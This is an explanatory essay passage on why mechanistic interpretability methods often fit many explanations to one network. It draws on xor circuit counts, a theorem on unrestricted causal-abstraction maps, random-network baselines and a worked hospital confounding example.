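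The meaning of $h_1$ is ambiguous too. It means "at least one input is 1" if we count any value above 0.5 as true, but "both inputs are 1" if we count only values above 1.5. Either reading fits the whole network, because the other three neurons are enough to determine the answer.

Interventions can show that the network uses both pairs, so neither is the full explanation. With inputs 0 and 0, setting $h_3$ to 1 makes the total 1, so the network outputs yes, while an explanation based only on $h_1$ and $h_2$ predicts no. With inputs 1 and 0, setting $h_2$ to 1 lowers the total to 0, so the network outputs no, while an explanation based only on $h_3$ and $h_4$ predicts yes.

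*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves a similar result for an even simpler network. Neurons A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. Running parts of this network separately cannot show whether the explanation is A, B or both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Setting each neuron in turn does identify the right explanation. According to the paper, this works because we know which neurons to set, and finding suitable interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem.

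### Counting explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for certain kinds of explanation. One network computed xor with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways, starting from circuits to find what each neuron computes, and starting from algorithms to find where the network might carry them out.

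| What they looked for | Requirement | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Gives every xor answer correctly when run alone | 85 |
| Readings of a circuit as logic gates | Each neuron's gate fits its inputs and its activation | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Algorithms | IIA of one | Both of the two tested |
| Ways to map those two algorithms onto neurons | IIA of one | 159 |

That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes a very simple function, even though the search left out those in which several neurons share one gate.

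Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, trained on various logic gates. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

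They also tried a larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones and has two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers. Unless the earlier layers contain no valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and the same algorithm counts again if it fits a different set of neurons. It is more worrying that two different algorithms both reached an IIA of one, because they explain differently how the network gets its answer.

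An xor network also has only four possible inputs (apart from noise), so there is little evidence to rule out wrong explanations. The hospital question has seven probabilities that can each take many values, so a wrong algorithm would probably fail on some of them. But a language model also has far more places where an algorithm could seem to fit. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why. That seems fair, although nobody has counted the explanations that fit a language model and shown that the problem persists.

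### When the map does the work

To test an algorithm, researchers need a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search usually looks for a linear map, which assigns each variable to certain directions in the state. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can achieve a perfect match with any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

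- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same states at any layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

None of these is far-fetched for a language model, except perhaps the last. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random parameters almost certainly keep every input distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding.

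The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose the network really adds $a$ and $b$ first, but a researcher claims that it adds $b$ and $c$ first. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (2, 5, 9). The researcher's algorithm predicts that swapping the intermediate sum will give 1 + 14 = 15, while swapping the sum that the network really computes would give 7 + 3 = 10. An unrestricted map can still produce 15:

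1. Each input leaves a different state, so the map can translate every state into a code made of several numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the input. The researcher lets one of these numbers stand for $b + c$.
2. In an ordinary run, the map translates the state into its code and back again, so nothing changes.
3. In a swap, the researcher takes the number that stands for $b + c$ from the source's code and puts it into the base's code. No ordinary input has this mixed code, so the map is free to translate it into any unused state, including one that makes the network output 15.

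If the map does this for every possible mixture, every swap gives the predicted answer. But whoever built the map worked out the sum 1 + 14, and the network never had to compute it, so the successful swaps don't show that the network does addition.

Philosophers had a similar argument about computation. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that, on a loose enough definition, every ordinary physical system carries out every finite computation, because we can pair its successive states with the steps of the computation afterwards. David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the system must also be one that would have responded correctly in situations that did not occur. Interchange interventions test for something like this, but the theorem shows that even they prove very little if any map is allowed.

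Sutter and colleagues also tried this on real language models. In their task, the model might read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a neural network as the map.

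The match was perfect for untrained models of every size, even though their parameters were random. The theorem doesn't apply to these models because they can't do the task, so this result is purely experimental. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With a linear map, the match improved roughly as the model did and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

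The unrestricted map worked on new sentences, but its IIA was low when the names in them had not appeared in the training sentences. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on anything else.

Even powerful maps did not make every algorithm fit. On the task of comparing two pairs of shapes, one of the tested algorithms first copies the first shape and does the remaining computation later. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map still being too small.

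### Convincing results from untrained networks

The "dead salmon" in the other paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found areas of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

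*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI, where probes, circuit searches and other methods have all found plausible explanations in random networks. Its remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real network and $B$ is the number of random copies, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least } T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

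With 20 random copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, it is about 0.01. If the real model and all its random copies score 100% in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, $p$ is 1, so the perfect match is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

The paper applies the test to three probes, using 100 random copies for each. One probe uses BERT's states to predict whether a film review is positive. It does much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but its score isn't statistically distinguishable from its scores on the random copies at any layer. The part-of-speech probe does better on the trained model than on the copies only at the middle layers.

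Another probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from its name in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Here the random copies keep the trained word vectors, which explain about 45% of the variation in location. The share explained falls to about 38% after the last randomised layer, while the trained layers increase it slightly. By the final layers, the difference between the trained model and the random copies is far larger than chance would explain.

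The test measures how much training adds beyond what is already in the input, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment even if the comparison fails. Words like "awful" strongly indicate sentiment, and a random network can pass on enough of this information for a probe to use. The paper also suggests milder comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy.

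According to the paper, beating a random network is a weak test. In the xor example, both pairs of neurons would pass easily, because random networks rarely compute xor. Comparison with a random copy can reveal that a method finds explanations even in random networks, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network.

### What it would take to show that a model adjusts for a confounder

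Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model adjusts for severity when it answers the hospital question, and doesn't just recall that treatments help. The researcher should use figures for which the methods give different answers, such as those in the earlier case. There, treatment raises recovery from 40% to 50% among severe patients but lowers it from 90% to 70% among mild ones. Half the patients are severe, so treating everyone instead of no one lowers overall recovery from 65% to 60%. Suppose also that doctors treat severe patients with probability 0.2 and mild ones with probability 0.8.

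The right answer is that treating everyone would not help. But among the patients in the records, 66% of the treated recovered and only 50% of the untreated, so the raw comparison says that it would. The researcher now copies one piece of information at a time from runs on other prompts. Each method predicts a different pattern of answers:

| What the researcher copies in | Adjusts only for common causes | Always averages over the groups | Compares raw rates | Recalls that treatments help |
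|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 80% of patients are severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment probabilities are 0.8 for severe and 0.2 for mild | No | No | No | Yes |
| A coin toss decided the treatment, which then affected severity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row is the earlier coin-toss case, in which severity is not a confounder and the raw comparison is correct. Treating everyone would raise recovery by 16 percentage points in this case, so a model that averages over the groups by default gets it wrong. Of these four methods, only one that accounts for what caused what gives the answers in the left-hand column.

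The researcher could test for the same pattern just by changing the prompt. Swapping states adds evidence that the model stores, say, the share of severe cases as a separate quantity, and uses it where the method says it should. To conclude from such swaps that the model adjusts for confounders, the researcher has to assume several things:

- The map that locates each quantity doesn't work out the answer itself.
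- Each swap changes only the intended quantity, and doesn't bring the other run's answer with it.
- No backup route in the model hides the effect of a swap or replaces the method being tested.
- The patched states are close enough to ordinary ones for the model to respond as it usually does.
- The list of methods includes the one the model really uses.
- The tested stories resemble the ones that the claim is about.

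Running the same search on random copies would help check the assumption about the map, and testing new kinds of story would help check the assumption about resemblance. As with altered questions, no experiment can show that the list of methods is complete.

### Allowing only simple maps

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This helped in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, where the accuracy of the linear match roughly tracked the model's performance. But the match was sometimes more accurate than the model, so a linear map may also supply part of the answer.

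Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the model stores the relevant quantities linearly. The evidence on this is mixed. They cite studies that found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A search for two directions could find a circle, but a search for only one would miss it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network also gave almost perfect answers that depended on weights a linear probe could barely read. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss a real mechanism, but allowing more complex maps may lead them to find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues see no general principle for balancing these risks.

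Simple mappings between neurons and logic gates also don't guarantee a unique explanation. In their circuit search, Méloux and colleagues matched each gate to one neuron and set the gate's value by the range in which the neuron's activation fell. They still found hundreds of interpretations per circuit.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help in the xor example, because both circuits have two neurons. Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks either. They ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron, and it is hard to see why we should.

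### Stating exactly what was measured

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state which quantity would answer their question (the estimand), which interventions they allow, and which explanations those interventions can't tell apart (an equivalence class).

The main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing a layer's states changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested. The result doesn't show that those states are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new attacks. A claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt is a counterfactual, and needs even stronger evidence.

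In the hospital example, the claim "the model adjusts for confounders" might become "replacing this state with one from a prompt where 80% of patients have severe cases changes the answer from no to yes in most similar stories". A reader can tell what would refute the second claim.

Stating the claim carefully doesn't reduce the number of explanations that fit, but it can show which evidence is missing. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that recovers concepts from pairs of texts, and note that it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if every severely ill patient in the researcher's prompts is also old, no swap between those prompts can show whether the model adjusts for severity or age.

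*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar proposal and shows that if some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. A researcher therefore can't make an explanation unique by testing it less. Researchers can still choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, but readers can see that choice if the researcher reports it.

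### Predicting new cases

An explanation that fits only the examples used to find it should fail on new ones. For example, the map that fit the untrained models perfectly failed when the names changed. New cases are therefore a good test of an explanation, as long as it makes precise predictions about them.

With the recovery rates above, treating everyone becomes beneficial once more than two-thirds of the patients are severe. If the model adjusts for severity, its answer should change from no to yes near that point, whether the story is about patients, crops or schools. It should also wrongly say yes if the true share of severe patients is 0.6 but the relevant state represents it as 0.7. A list of stored answers might produce some of this by luck, but it would be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

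Researchers have begun to test such predictions in other areas. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on olympiad mathematics. Each entry receives a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still solve it after a certain kind of change. For one geometry problem, the organisers replaced a triangle's side lengths with variables and wrote a program that calculates the new answer. They plan to use 180 problems and at least eight models.

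In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, a simple probe of the model's internal states was right 58% of the time about whether the model would fail. A simple classifier based on the model's confidence while it wrote its reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error are wide, but the higher score came from the method that reveals less about how the model solves problems. Predicting when a model will fail is useful to a hospital and may be possible without explaining why the model fails.

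Štefánik and colleagues cite other attempts to use a model's circuits or attention patterns to recognise generalisation, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that circuits often fail to generalise. This may be because the circuit was wrong, or because the model uses a different method on the new questions. In the hospital example, a model might adjust for severity when the numbers are simple and rely on recall when they aren't. An explanation that is right about the easy questions could then be useless for the rest.

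Testing the network on new inputs also can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same output for every input. Both circuits in the xor example correctly predict all of the network's answers, so the only way to tell them apart is to run experiments that change individual neurons.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Some differences between explanations don't matter for the question being asked. In the hospital example, a model could average the recovery rates over both groups and then subtract, which gives 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05. It could instead find the treatment's effect within each group and then average, which gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.05. Or it could weight individual patients. If these are the only explanations left, a researcher who can't tell which one the model uses can still say that it adjusts for severity, because all three methods do so.

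*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a system. They note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

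Whether this is satisfying depends on what a mechanistic explanation is supposed to do. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism by its parts, what they do, and how they are organised to produce a result. On that view, averaging first and subtracting first are different mechanisms, and an explanation that doesn't identify which one the model uses is incomplete. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) treats an explanation as an account of how the result would have differed if something else had been different. By that standard, the order matters only if some intervention reveals it.

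Realists think that the network carries out one particular algorithm, so they have good reason to want more than an explanation that fits the network. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realism makes identifiability more important, because realists still need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

Two methods may also agree only within a certain range. If the hospital has never treated a severe patient, it has no recovery rate for treated severe patients to include in an average. A model that weights individual patients might leave them out and report the result for mild ones, while a model that averages over the groups would have to estimate the missing rate without data. The two methods could then recommend opposite policies for severe patients, even if they had given the same answer to every earlier question.

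The biggest practical difficulty is finding all the explanations that have to agree. Méloux and colleagues could list the circuits of their XOR network because it had only six hidden neurons. For a language model, researchers can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and these are likely to be similar because people tend to look for methods they would use themselves.
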